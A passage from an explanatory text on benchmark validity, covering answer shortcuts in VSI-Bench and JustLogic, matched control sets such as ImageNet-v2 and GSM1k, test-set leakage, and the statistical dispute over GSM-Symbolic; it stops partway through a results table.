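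The measured gain from training depends partly on how answers are scored. Before training, Qwen2-7B often began its answers to CV-Bench questions with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave those answers credit for a random guess. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would have come from learning the answer format. On MMMU, the gain is −0.7 when measured by the probability of the correct option and +5.4 by ordinary accuracy, so the finding that training adds almost nothing there depends somewhat on the measure.

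A model can also use the answers to some questions about a room to answer others about the same room. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room in the same part, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. This kind of leak is much larger in some other benchmarks. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, audited 115 video benchmarks with similar attacks. On TimeScope, a model that had the answers to other questions about the same video beat chance by 82 points. As a control, Song and colleagues shuffled the gold answers among questions with the same number of options. This keeps any bias toward a particular option, such as C, but breaks the link between questions and answers, so most attacks should fail. In 402 of 447 cases, the attack's lead over chance was no longer distinguishable from zero.

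### Finding out what the model learned

A trained language model gives each question a bias score, but the score doesn't show which pattern the model used. Brown and colleagues therefore also use a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are hand-chosen features, such as the kind of object in the question and the average size of such objects in the other four parts. It trains in seconds and shows how much each feature contributed.

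On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the random forest scored 61.4, compared with 29.9 for a baseline that relies on the most frequent answers. The average size of each kind of object accounted for 97% of the measured feature importance. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a solver can answer "90" without watching the video. This shortcut fails for ceiling lights, which average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm. The benchmark's makers could remove the dishwasher questions or find dishwashers of unusual size.

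Features like these can leak the answer by accident. For example, one feature might be how often the question's gold answer occurs in the other parts. Computing it requires looking up the answer that the forest is supposed to predict. Brown and colleagues excluded all such features and suggest a simple check. Shuffling the gold answers of the fifth part should not change any of its feature values.

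*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) tested the importance of typical sizes by writing them into the prompt. The researchers averaged the object and room sizes in VSI-Bench's own answers and gave the averages to LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B along with the questions. The model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.64 on object size and from 0.14 to 0.61 on distances between objects, where VLM-3R, a model trained specially for spatial questions, scored 0.49. The averages included the answers to the questions being scored, which the five-part procedure avoids, so the gain on object size may be somewhat inflated. The model also had the video, so the experiment shows that typical sizes help a great deal but doesn't show that they are enough on their own.

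The forest can only use features that someone thought to include, while the language model has no such limit but is harder to interpret. The two methods also pick out largely different questions. Brown and colleagues chose 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal with the language model and 1,000 with the forest, and only 68 were on both lists. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since only the language model's scores had the zero-shot part subtracted. Like any partial-input baseline, both methods miss patterns that combine the text with the image, so a small gain is only a lower limit on what a model could learn.

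### Does removing the flagged questions help?

If a bias lets models answer questions without the video, removing the questions affected by that bias should make models' scores depend more on the video. Brown and colleagues measured this with the *vision-blind gap*, a model's score with the video minus its score without it.

Training LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions generated from other rooms with VSI-Bench's templates raised its score with the video by 20.4 points, to 57.1. But its score without the video also rose, by 18.8 points to 44.7, so most of the apparent progress didn't require the video.

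They then used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions, such as those about objects close to the typical size for their kind. The score without the video fell to 32.0 and the score with it to 48.7, which widened the gap to 16.7. Any removal could change the gap by chance, so they also removed 54% of the questions at random, ten times. The gap after random removal averaged 12.4, the same as before any removal, so the wider gap came from which questions the filters removed.

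Part of that difference could come from the changed mix of question types. An automatic version of the method gives some idea of how much. It repeatedly removes the questions the forest scores as most biased and recalculates the scores. When it removed the same share of every question type, the gap widened to 14.1 points, compared with 12.2 for random removal. The mix stayed the same, so it can't explain this difference of about two points.

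The gap widened most for the two models with the highest blind scores. For five others, it changed by −0.5 to +2.2 points. Removing the patterns has little effect on a model that hasn't learned them.

MMMU was a negative control, since the procedure had found few patterns there to remove. When Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions with the largest gains from training, the gap of another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, moved from 6.7 to 7.5. In 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8, so the targeted removal did no better than chance. But this model's gap had also barely changed on the shortened VSI-Bench, where there were many patterns to remove, so it might have barely changed on MMMU even if the removed questions had contained strong patterns.

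Other researchers now use the shortened VSI-Bench to argue that their models understand space. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models scored 62.7 and 63.3 on the original and only 6.3 points lower on the shortened version, and cites this as evidence that they don't rely on shortcuts. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, because LLaVA-Video-7B lost almost as much (5.4 points) before its special training, when it had learned few of the patterns, and 8.4 points after it. The scores of the two *Ouroboros-Spatial* models without the video would be more informative.

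### Scoring models where the shortcut fails

Once researchers have found a shortcut, they can also keep the benchmark as it is and re-score models on the items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as Gururangan and colleagues did with the hard pairs in SNLI. If researchers saved the models' answers, they don't need to run the models again.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a bias in *JustLogic*, their own benchmark of deductive reasoning. A program writes a paragraph of premises and a statement, and the model has to decide whether the premises make the statement true, false or uncertain. The true and false statements are the argument's conclusion or its negation, so their content always occurs in the paragraph. The program takes the uncertain statements from elsewhere. On average, a true or false statement shares a run of about ten words with its paragraph, compared with 2.5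 for an uncertain one.

Chen and colleagues wrote a rule that answers "uncertain" when the statement's content doesn't occur in the paragraph, and otherwise chooses between "true" and "false" by checking for negating phrases. The rule does no reasoning, but it scored 71.8% on the 1,050 test items, above six of the ten language models they tested and just below the human average of 73.0%.

Less specific baselines would have missed most of this. A bag-of-words model given the paragraph and the statement scored 37.0%, barely above the 35.0% for always answering "uncertain". It counts words but doesn't compare the two texts. A classifier given only the statement scored 63.2% because of a second flaw. The program usually wrapped true and false statements in a phrase such as "The claim that … holds true" but left most of the uncertain ones bare. When a similar classifier was also given the paragraph,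 its score fell to 38.4%, so the extra words seem to have made the clue harder to detect.

Chen and colleagues then re-scored the models on the items that the rule gets wrong.

| Solver | All items | Items the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 55.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 57.8% | 55.1% |
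| Human average | 73.0% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.5's lead grew over seven of the nine other models, and its lead over Llama3-70B went from 24.2 to 34.1 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shortcut had inflated the weaker models' scores and hidden some of how far they trailed the best one. People did slightly better where the rule fails, so they probably weren't using it, though only 18 people took part, each answering seven questions.

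Llama3-8B doesn't fit this explanation. It is one of the weakest models, but it lost only 2.7 points and overtook Llama3-70B. The likely reason is that the two sets have different shares of uncertain items. The rule is good at identifying uncertain statements, so only about 18% of the items it gets wrong are uncertain, compared with 35% of the whole test. Llama3-70B answers "uncertain" 56% of the time, which lowers its score more on a set with few uncertain items. Llama3-8B gives that answer 35% of the time, about the same as the share of uncertain items in the whole test.

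The published scores for each answer allow a rough estimate of how much the change in the mix of answers matters. If both models kept the same accuracy on true, false and uncertain items and only the mix changed, GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B would grow to about 30 points. The mix would then account for about six of the ten extra points, leaving about four for the shortcut. To isolate the shortcut's effect, the re-scored items would need the same mix of answers as the full test.

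## When is a control set a fair match?

Re-scoring JustLogic also changed the mix of answers by accident, and that seems to have caused part of the change in the models' scores. Any comparison of two sets carries this risk, because every difference between them that affects scores contributes to the gap.

Two sets are a fair match if they are alike in everything that affects scores, except the one property being compared. So far that property has been the supposed source of difficulty, but researchers also build matched sets to check high scores. They write new items that resemble the published ones and are meant to differ only in that no model or developer has seen them.

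*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares statistic matching with repeating a drug trial for a disease linked to age. The two trials are comparable only if the new patients have the same mix of ages as the old ones or the researchers reweight the results. Researchers can easily find out a patient's age or a passage's length, but they have to estimate an item's difficulty.

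### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

ImageNet is a collection of photos sorted into 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". Its makers gathered images from Flickr and other sites, asked paid online workers which ones showed the intended class, and kept those that a convincing majority accepted. For years, researchers compared image models on the same 50,000 validation images and adjusted their models to do better on them. The scores might have stopped reflecting how well the models handle new images.

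In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-v2, a new set of 10,000 images. They took photos uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the original ImageNet photos and showed them to workers in grids of 48, with instructions based on ImageNet's. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of those workers who picked it as an example of the class.

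The grids also contained original ImageNet images, which let the researchers estimate how selection frequency was distributed within each original class. They then drew ten new images per class to match that distribution. If 40% of the original goldfish had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, four of the ten new goldfish would come from that range.

The match was good by this measure, with an average selection frequency of 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the original ones. But every model did worse on the new set, most by 11 to 14 points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the accuracy of AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

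Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts. Let *S* be the original images and *S*′ the new ones, and let *D* and *D*′ be the unlimited supplies of images that the two collection procedures could have produced. If *A* is a model's accuracy, then

*A*(*S*) − *A*(*S*′) = [*A*(*S*) − *A*(*D*)] + [*A*(*D*) − *A*(*D*′)] + [*A*(*D*′) − *A*(*S*′)].

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, which is how much the model gained from being tuned on these particular images. The second is the *distribution gap*, the effect of systematic differences between the two procedures. The third is luck in drawing the new images. With 10,000 images, luck accounts for at most about one point (at 95% confidence).

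To separate the first two parts, Recht and colleagues compared many models. Later models built on more years of tuning, so they should have lost more accuracy if tuning had caused the drop, but they lost slightly less. Accuracy on the new images was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that had scored 60% lost 13.6 points and one that had scored 80% lost 11.4. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, although they could not rule out a form of tuning that had helped all models equally.

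They also drew two other sets from the same pool of candidates, using different rules.

| Rule for choosing the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the original (ImageNet-v2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

So choosing different images from the same pool could change scores by 14 points. The middle row also suggests that something was wrong with the matching. Models did worse on those images than on the original ones, even though the new images had a much higher average selection frequency (0.85 against 0.71).

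### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain what went wrong. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and then "matches" the piles by keeping only the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. The remaining fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but on the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time. The first ten flips can't reveal this difference because they were used to choose which coins to keep.

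Nobody had screened the candidate images from Flickr, so on average they were worse examples of their class than ImageNet's images. With about ten workers per image, the measured selection frequency (the share of those workers who picked the image) can easily be 0.1 too high or too low. Suppose a candidate's measured value is 0.8. If the pool contains more images with true values near 0.7 than near 0.9, the candidate's true value (the share of all possible workers who would pick it) is more likely to be 0.7 than 0.9. Higher true values are more common among ImageNet's images, so an ImageNet image is better on average than a candidate with the same measured value, even though the errors for each image average out to zero.

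A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true selection frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution, Beta(*α*, *β*), which is a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1 and has the mean *α*/(*α* + *β*). Suppose the target, the original test set, follows Beta(*α* + 1, *β*), which is shifted upward. If *n* workers judge each image and the researchers match on the measured values, the true selection frequencies in the new set follow the mixture

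*n*/(*n* + *α* + *β*) × target + (*α* + *β*)/(*n* + *α* + *β*) × pool.

In this model, the target distribution is the pool's distribution multiplied by a factor proportional to the true value *s*, so a perfect procedure would accept each candidate with a probability proportional to *s*. The researchers know only that *k* of the *n* workers picked the image, and the best estimate of *s* from that is (*α* + *k*)/(*α* + *β* + *n*). For images with true value *s*, *k* averages *ns*, so the chance of acceptance is proportional to *α* + *ns*. The *ns* term alone would produce the target distribution, but the constant *α* adds images regardless of their quality, in the same distribution as the pool.

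With *α* = *β* = 2 and *n* = 10, the new set's average is 0.57, which gives a weight of 10/14 (71%) to the target's mean of 0.60 and 4/14 (29%) to the unscreened pool's mean of 0.50. The target's weight rises to 91% with 40 workers per image and reaches 99% with 396. The real distributions have other shapes, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

### Measuring the images again

If this explanation is right, new measurements should show that the ImageNet-v2 images are worse examples than they had seemed. Engstrom and colleagues mixed images from both sets in the same grids and had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, which had been two points ahead in the earlier measurements.

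Both averages were higher than in 2019, perhaps because the researchers paid more and screened the workers. To check whether these changes had caused the reversal, they reanalyzed the 2019 data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, which is consistent with the formula. When they used five workers' answers to choose the images and the other workers' answers to check them, the first group's answers overstated the selection frequency of the chosen images by 2 to 3 points.

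The remaining question was how much this had lowered accuracy. Reweighting the ImageNet-v2 images to match the original set on the 40-worker measurements reduced the average drop from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because measurements from 40 workers are still noisy. A standard correction, which estimates the bias from how the result changes when one worker's answers are left out, gave a drop of 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5.

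About eight of the nearly twelve points therefore came from a difference in a property the two sets were supposed to match on. The exact figure depends on the assumed shape of the distributions, although Engstrom and colleagues got similar results with simpler and more complex versions of their model. More of the drop could come from differences in how strict workers are, which the model ignores, or from the original images having passed two rounds of judging, years apart, while the new ones passed only one.

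The correction also weakens the earlier argument about tuning. With the correction, each additional point of accuracy on the original set corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 additional points on the new one, instead of 1.13 ± 0.05, so it is no longer clear that later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. There is still no sign that they lost more, but tuning could explain some of the remaining 3.6-point drop.

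### Are the new images harder for people?

If ImageNet-v2 is harder, people should do worse on it too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues found in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) that people do only slightly worse. Five of the researchers trained themselves on the 1,000 classes and then labeled 1,000 images from each set, shuffled together. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the image.

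| Solver | Original images | ImageNet-v2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

Starting near 100% doesn't explain why the people lost less than the models. Human A started below two of the models and still lost less than a point. Humans A, B and C had reviewed labels for these images at least six months earlier, but D and E, who had not, lost about as little. With 1,000 images per set, any one person's true loss could be a point or two larger than measured, but a loss of 5 to 8 points for all five is very unlikely.

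This doesn't contradict the finding about selection frequency, because an online worker skimming a grid of 48 pictures may pass over a partly hidden object that a trained person, looking at one image at a time, easily identifies. The new images are harder for models and less obvious to a casual viewer, but not harder for someone who has studied the classes. ImageNet-v2 is therefore a poor match for testing whether years of tuning had inflated the scores, but it does support the claim that models of that time coped less well than trained people with slightly unusual images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that two later models beat the best of the five people on the original images, but that comparison did not include ImageNet-v2.

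*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the drop on ImageNet-v2 to the grading. The usual score accepts only one label per photo, but many photos show several things, such as a desk with a laptop and a mug on it. The paper reports that 48% of the ImageNet-v2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original ImageNet images. When the researchers accepted any valid label, the drop across their 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

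However, the labels for the two sets came from separate annotation projects. If the people who labeled ImageNet-v2 were more generous, they would have found more valid labels and also raised the models' scores on that set. Anzaku and colleagues cite Shankar and colleagues, who labeled samples from both sets and found multiple valid labels for 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the original ones. Under those labels, models still scored 5 to 8 points lower on the new images. Single-label grading probably explains some of the drop, but measuring how much would require one team to label both sets to the same standard.

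### A fresh set of school maths problems

By 2024, language models were scoring above 90% on GSM8K, and many people suspected that the test problems were in the training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of new problems written by people. GSM-Symbolic, by contrast, changes the names and numbers in existing GSM8K problems.

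The researchers matched difficulty by number of steps and size of answer. They estimated how many steps each GSM8K problem takes by counting the calculations in its published solution. They then showed each writer three problems with a given number of steps and asked for a new one with the same number, keeping the share of problems at each step count the same as in GSM8K. The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded every problem on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419. An audit reduced these to 1,375. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, so the researchers discarded another 170 problems to make the sizes match, which left 1,205.

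They checked the match in three ways, none of them very sensitive:

- Nineteen people looked at groups of five problems and tried to spot the one from GSM1k. They succeeded 21.8% of the time in 1,205 attempts, when guessing would give 20%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in either direction about one time in nine.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. With so few people, GSM1k could still be about 10% slower to solve.
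- Two language models trained before GSM8K came out did about equally well on both sets. One of them was GPT-2, whose largest version got 0.9% on GSM8K and 0.7% on GSM1k. A model that fails almost everything can't show which set is harder.

The results below come from the full list of 63 models. The last column gives the change when the researchers used a different prompt, with worked examples from outside GSM8K.

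| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 | −0.1 |

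The p-values labeled two-tailed in the paper are actually one-tailed, so they overstate the significance of the drops. In a two-tailed test at the 5% level, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and two did significantly better. By chance alone, we would expect one or two models in each group. Some models had clearly gained from something specific to GSM8K, but the last column shows that a gap of a few points for one model can disappear with another prompt.

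The differences between models are also better evidence of a fair match than the three direct checks. If GSM1k were simply harder, models with similar GSM8K scores should have lost about the same amount. But Math-Shepherd lost seven points and Claude 3 Opus gained two, although their GSM8K scores were within three points of each other. A hidden difference between the sets could still explain this if it hurts small models more than large ones, since most of the models that lost a lot were small.

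Seeing the test problems in training may explain only part of the drop in accuracy on GSM1k. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to drop more, but the correlation was modest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

### Does the noise argument apply to GSM1k?

The bias in ImageNet-v2 required both a pool of items that was worse than the target and a noisy measurement of quality to select from it. The final selection for GSM1k used the size of the answer, which is known exactly, so the same bias can't arise there. The number of steps is a rough measure of difficulty, but the GSM1k researchers used it to tell writers what to write, not to select items from a pool.

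Having a second person solve each problem is the selection step that could have shifted the difficulty. It removed 689 problems, about a third of the total. Some had wrong answers or unclear wording, but others must have been sound problems that the second person got wrong, and those would mostly have been harder. Removing them would make GSM1k easier, which fits the slightly higher scores of some strong models. If so, the true gaps are larger than the measured ones.

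A more serious worry is that the sets may differ in difficulty in ways that step count and answer size don't capture. Two problems can each take four steps and have answers of the same size, while one tells a familiar story and the other includes an irrelevant number or an awkward unit. Nobody matched the sets on these features, and the checks with people were too small to detect a modest difference.

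The models in that table are now outdated, but newer models are still exposed to test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four publicly available base models keep writing after they had answered a GSM8K question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of the test problems word for word, with their answers, while the other three reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. This method finds leaks without a matched set, but it can't measure how much they raise scores. Counting every leaked problem as wrong lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%, which is surely too low, since the model could probably solve some of those problems without having seen them. Its score on a well-matched fresh set would be a better estimate.

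### When "no difference found" means little

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) set a formal standard for matching a control set to a benchmark. They wrote new questions to match one category of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and required the new set to meet four criteria. Both sets had to be equally hard for models that predate TruthfulQA, a trained classifier had to be unable to tell the sets apart, the new questions had to be about as similar in meaning to one another as the originals were, and people had to be unable to pick out the new ones. They left out the questions that TruthfulQA's makers had filtered with a version of GPT-3, because that version no longer exists and nobody can repeat the filtering.

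The new set passed all four tests, and some of the 20 models Haimes and colleagues then tried scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. But a set passes each test when the researchers find no significant difference, which is more likely when they collect less data. For Davinci-002, one of the older models, the two sets differed by 3.3 points with a margin of ±8.0, so the true difference could be as large as 11 points, the same as GPT-4's measured inflation.

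A better rule is to decide in advance how large a mismatch is tolerable, and to accept the control set only if the whole margin of error around the measured mismatch falls within that limit. For example, if the claimed effect of exposure is ten points on a model's score, the checks should rule out a difference in difficulty of more than two or three points.

### Building a fair control set

For a text benchmark, the properties to match usually include source, length, question type, the mix of gold answers, the number of steps and the number of acceptable answers. Both sets should also go through the same filters and gold-answer checks. LAMBADA's control set went through neither of the benchmark's filters, which made the gap in scores between the two sets hard to interpret.

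Matching on too much is also a mistake. Suppose the invented reading test is meant to show that combining distant facts is hard. If its makers choose control items that take people just as long to answer, those items will be hard for some other reason, and the gap between the two sets may vanish even though combining distant facts is hard.

Properties that can be measured exactly, such as length, need to be measured only once. If people or models have to judge a property, the judgments used to select items can't also be used to check the match. The simplest safeguard is to split the judges at random, select items with one group's answers and check the match with the other's. The judges should see items from both sets mixed together, without knowing which is which. Removing obviously poor candidates before matching, with a separate group of judges, also helps because the bias shrinks as the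 pool comes to resemble the target. When Engstrom and colleagues did this with the 2019 data, models scored higher on the resulting set.

A small mismatch can have a large effect on accuracy. In ImageNet-v2, a 4.5-point deficit in selection frequency was associated with a loss of about 8 points in accuracy. At that rate, selection frequency would have to match to within about one point to keep the error in accuracy below two points.

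The number of items depends on the smallest gap worth detecting. If a model's accuracy is *p*₁ on one set and *p*₂ on the other, and the gap is *d* = *p*₁ − *p*₂, each set needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

items. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of finding a real gap of that size with a two-tailed test at the 5% level. For a model that scores 80% on the original set, the formula gives these sizes.

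| True gap | Items needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 |
| 5 points | 1,090 |
| 2 points | 6,500 |
| 1 point | 25,600 |

With 200 items in each set, the invented test is large enough to detect its 58-point gap but would often miss a 10-point one. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and GSM1k has 1,205, so for a model scoring near 80%, comparing them can reliably detect a gap of about 4.5 points or more. Most leading models in 2024 showed no gap, but their GSM8K scores could therefore still have been inflated by a point or two.

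Writing more control items reduces the margin of error only up to a point, because the original set is also a sample. For a model with accuracy near 80%, the margin of error on the difference between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores is about ±3.1 points. Unlimited new problems would reduce it only to ±2.2.

Adding items to a control set reduces only the part of the gap due to chance. ImageNet-v2 had 10,000 images, enough to measure accuracy to within a percentage point, but imperfect matching still shifted accuracy by about eight percentage points.

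## Can a rewritten test be harder for reasons nobody intended?

Rewriting existing items seems to avoid most of these matching problems. Changing the names and numbers in a maths problem leaves the steps the same, so the new version should be about as hard as the original for anyone who hasn't memorised the answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K and concluded that language models probably imitate reasoning rather than reason. Critics have since disputed both the paper's statistics and its items.

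### The case for imitation

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 GSM8K test problems at random and turned each into a template by replacing the names and numbers with variables. Each variable had a range of values, and the values had to meet conditions such as producing a whole-number answer. They drew 50 variants from each template to make 50 new versions of the 100-question test. They read ten variants of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

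Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 22 scored lower on the variants than on the original questions, although GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points. Scores also differed between versions of the test. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst were about 15 points apart. Changing only the names had little effect on the average, while changing the numbers lowered it more. The researchers argue that someone who understands a problem can solve it whatever the names and numbers are. They suggest that the models instead reproduce solution steps from their training data, which may also have included the original questions.

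Their second test, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Every model did worse on this test than on the ordinary variants. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Adding eight solved variants of the same problem to the prompt, all without the extra clause, helped some weaker models but not several of the stronger ones.

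### Was the drop larger than luck?

The first dispute was about the ordinary variants. Phi-3.5-mini got 88.0% on the original questions and averaged 82.1% on the 50 new variants, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a t-test that treats the 88.0% as an exact value. The average over 50 variants has a standard error of 3.4/√50, or about 0.5 points, so under this test the drop of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors.

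But the original test is only one version. If it were like the other 50, its score would vary as theirs do, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, which puts 88.0% only 1.7 standard deviations above the average. Roughly one version in twelve would land at least that far above or below the average. By the same measure, Phi-2's drop from 53.0% to 41.4% is 3.3 standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to chance.

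*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024), an early critique, pointed out that the variation between versions is also unsurprising. If a model gets 82% of questions right and its errors fall at random, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The critique also compared each model's two scores as if they were from unrelated sets of questions. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. A joint test on seven models, the largest from each family, gave weak evidence of a general drop (p = 0.047).

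Treating the sets as unrelated is too cautious, because both contain the same 100 templates. Some templates are much harder than others, but that affects both scores alike, so it shouldn't count as noise in the difference between them. The critique was based only on the published averages, which don't allow the questions to be paired.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critique's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner would solve either every variant of a problem or none, so any variation counts against the model. Variation does rule out flawless reasoning, but it could also come from a model that plans each solution correctly and sometimes makes an arithmetic mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people rarely make mistakes on such problems, but they report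 no human scores.

### Comparing each question with its own variants

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 25 models again, which gave them the answer to every question. They could then use a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates how hard each template is and how much the rewriting changed the results. If *p* is the probability that a language model solves a question from template *t*, then

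log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *variant* + *u*ₜ.

Here *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of a correct answer, and *variant* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a rewritten one. The *fixed effects* *β*₀ and *β*₁ are the same for all templates. The *random effect* *u*ₜ is positive for an easy template and negative for a hard one. Rewriting multiplies the odds by the *odds ratio*, e^*β*₁, so a ratio below 1 means the variants were harder.

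The *u*ₜ term is needed because variants of one template are not independent. A model that can't work out a discount will probably miss all 50 variants of a discount problem, so those 50 errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. On 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma-2-27B got the original and every variant right or got them all wrong.

To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues refitted the formula 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random with replacement, keeping each template's original and variants together. Their p-value is twice the share of fits in which the effect went in the less common direction. In an earlier analysis, they had fitted the formula only once per model and found ten significant results. Repeated fitting reduced that to eight, all of them drops. After they corrected for testing 20 models, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

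The other 12 models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and the average change was a loss of 5.3 points. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 7.1 points, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). With only 100 original questions, the study could easily miss a real drop of that size. The 19 drops are not independent of one another, though, because every model answered the same original questions, and if those happened to be easy, all the models would score higher on them.

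The new runs also cast doubt on the most extreme results of 2024. Gemma-7B had the largest drop in the original table, from 50.0% to 25.6%, but in the new runs it scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants. The original variant score looks like a copying error, because its average and standard deviation are identical to those of the model's instruction-tuned version. Four other pairs of models match in the same way. Llama 3 8B appeared to gain 13.6 points in the original table but lost 7.6 in the new runs. These models account for two of the four significant differences in the ICLR Blogposts critique.

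### Larger numbers in the variants

If the variants were harder, the new numbers may be the reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues printed one template as an illustration, based on a problem about toys. A child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube held 14. In the template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original problem or any other with a total or answer that small.

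Długosz and colleagues found the same tendency across the whole set. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of numbers was 12 percentage points, meaning that at some cutoff the share of smaller numbers was 12 points higher in the originals. They measure a question's load of digits by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in its text:

*γ* = Σ log₁₀ *n*.

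For the original toy problem, *γ* is log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 = 1.491 + 0.903 + 0.954 + 1.792 = 5.14. One of its variants has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, which gives 1.851 + 1.672 + 1.477 + 2.377 = 7.38. Both problems take the same steps, but the variant's *γ* is 2.24 higher.

Adding *γ* to the mixed-effects model separates the effect of larger numbers from any other effect of rewriting. For Phi-2, each extra unit of *γ* multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so an increase of 2.24 multiplies them by 0.76^2.24, or 0.54. If Phi-2 solved the original toy problem 60% of the time, the larger numbers alone would lower that to about 45%.

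The table lists the eight models with significant drops. The last two columns show the odds ratio and p-value after controlling for *γ*.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlled | p, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | < 0.001 |
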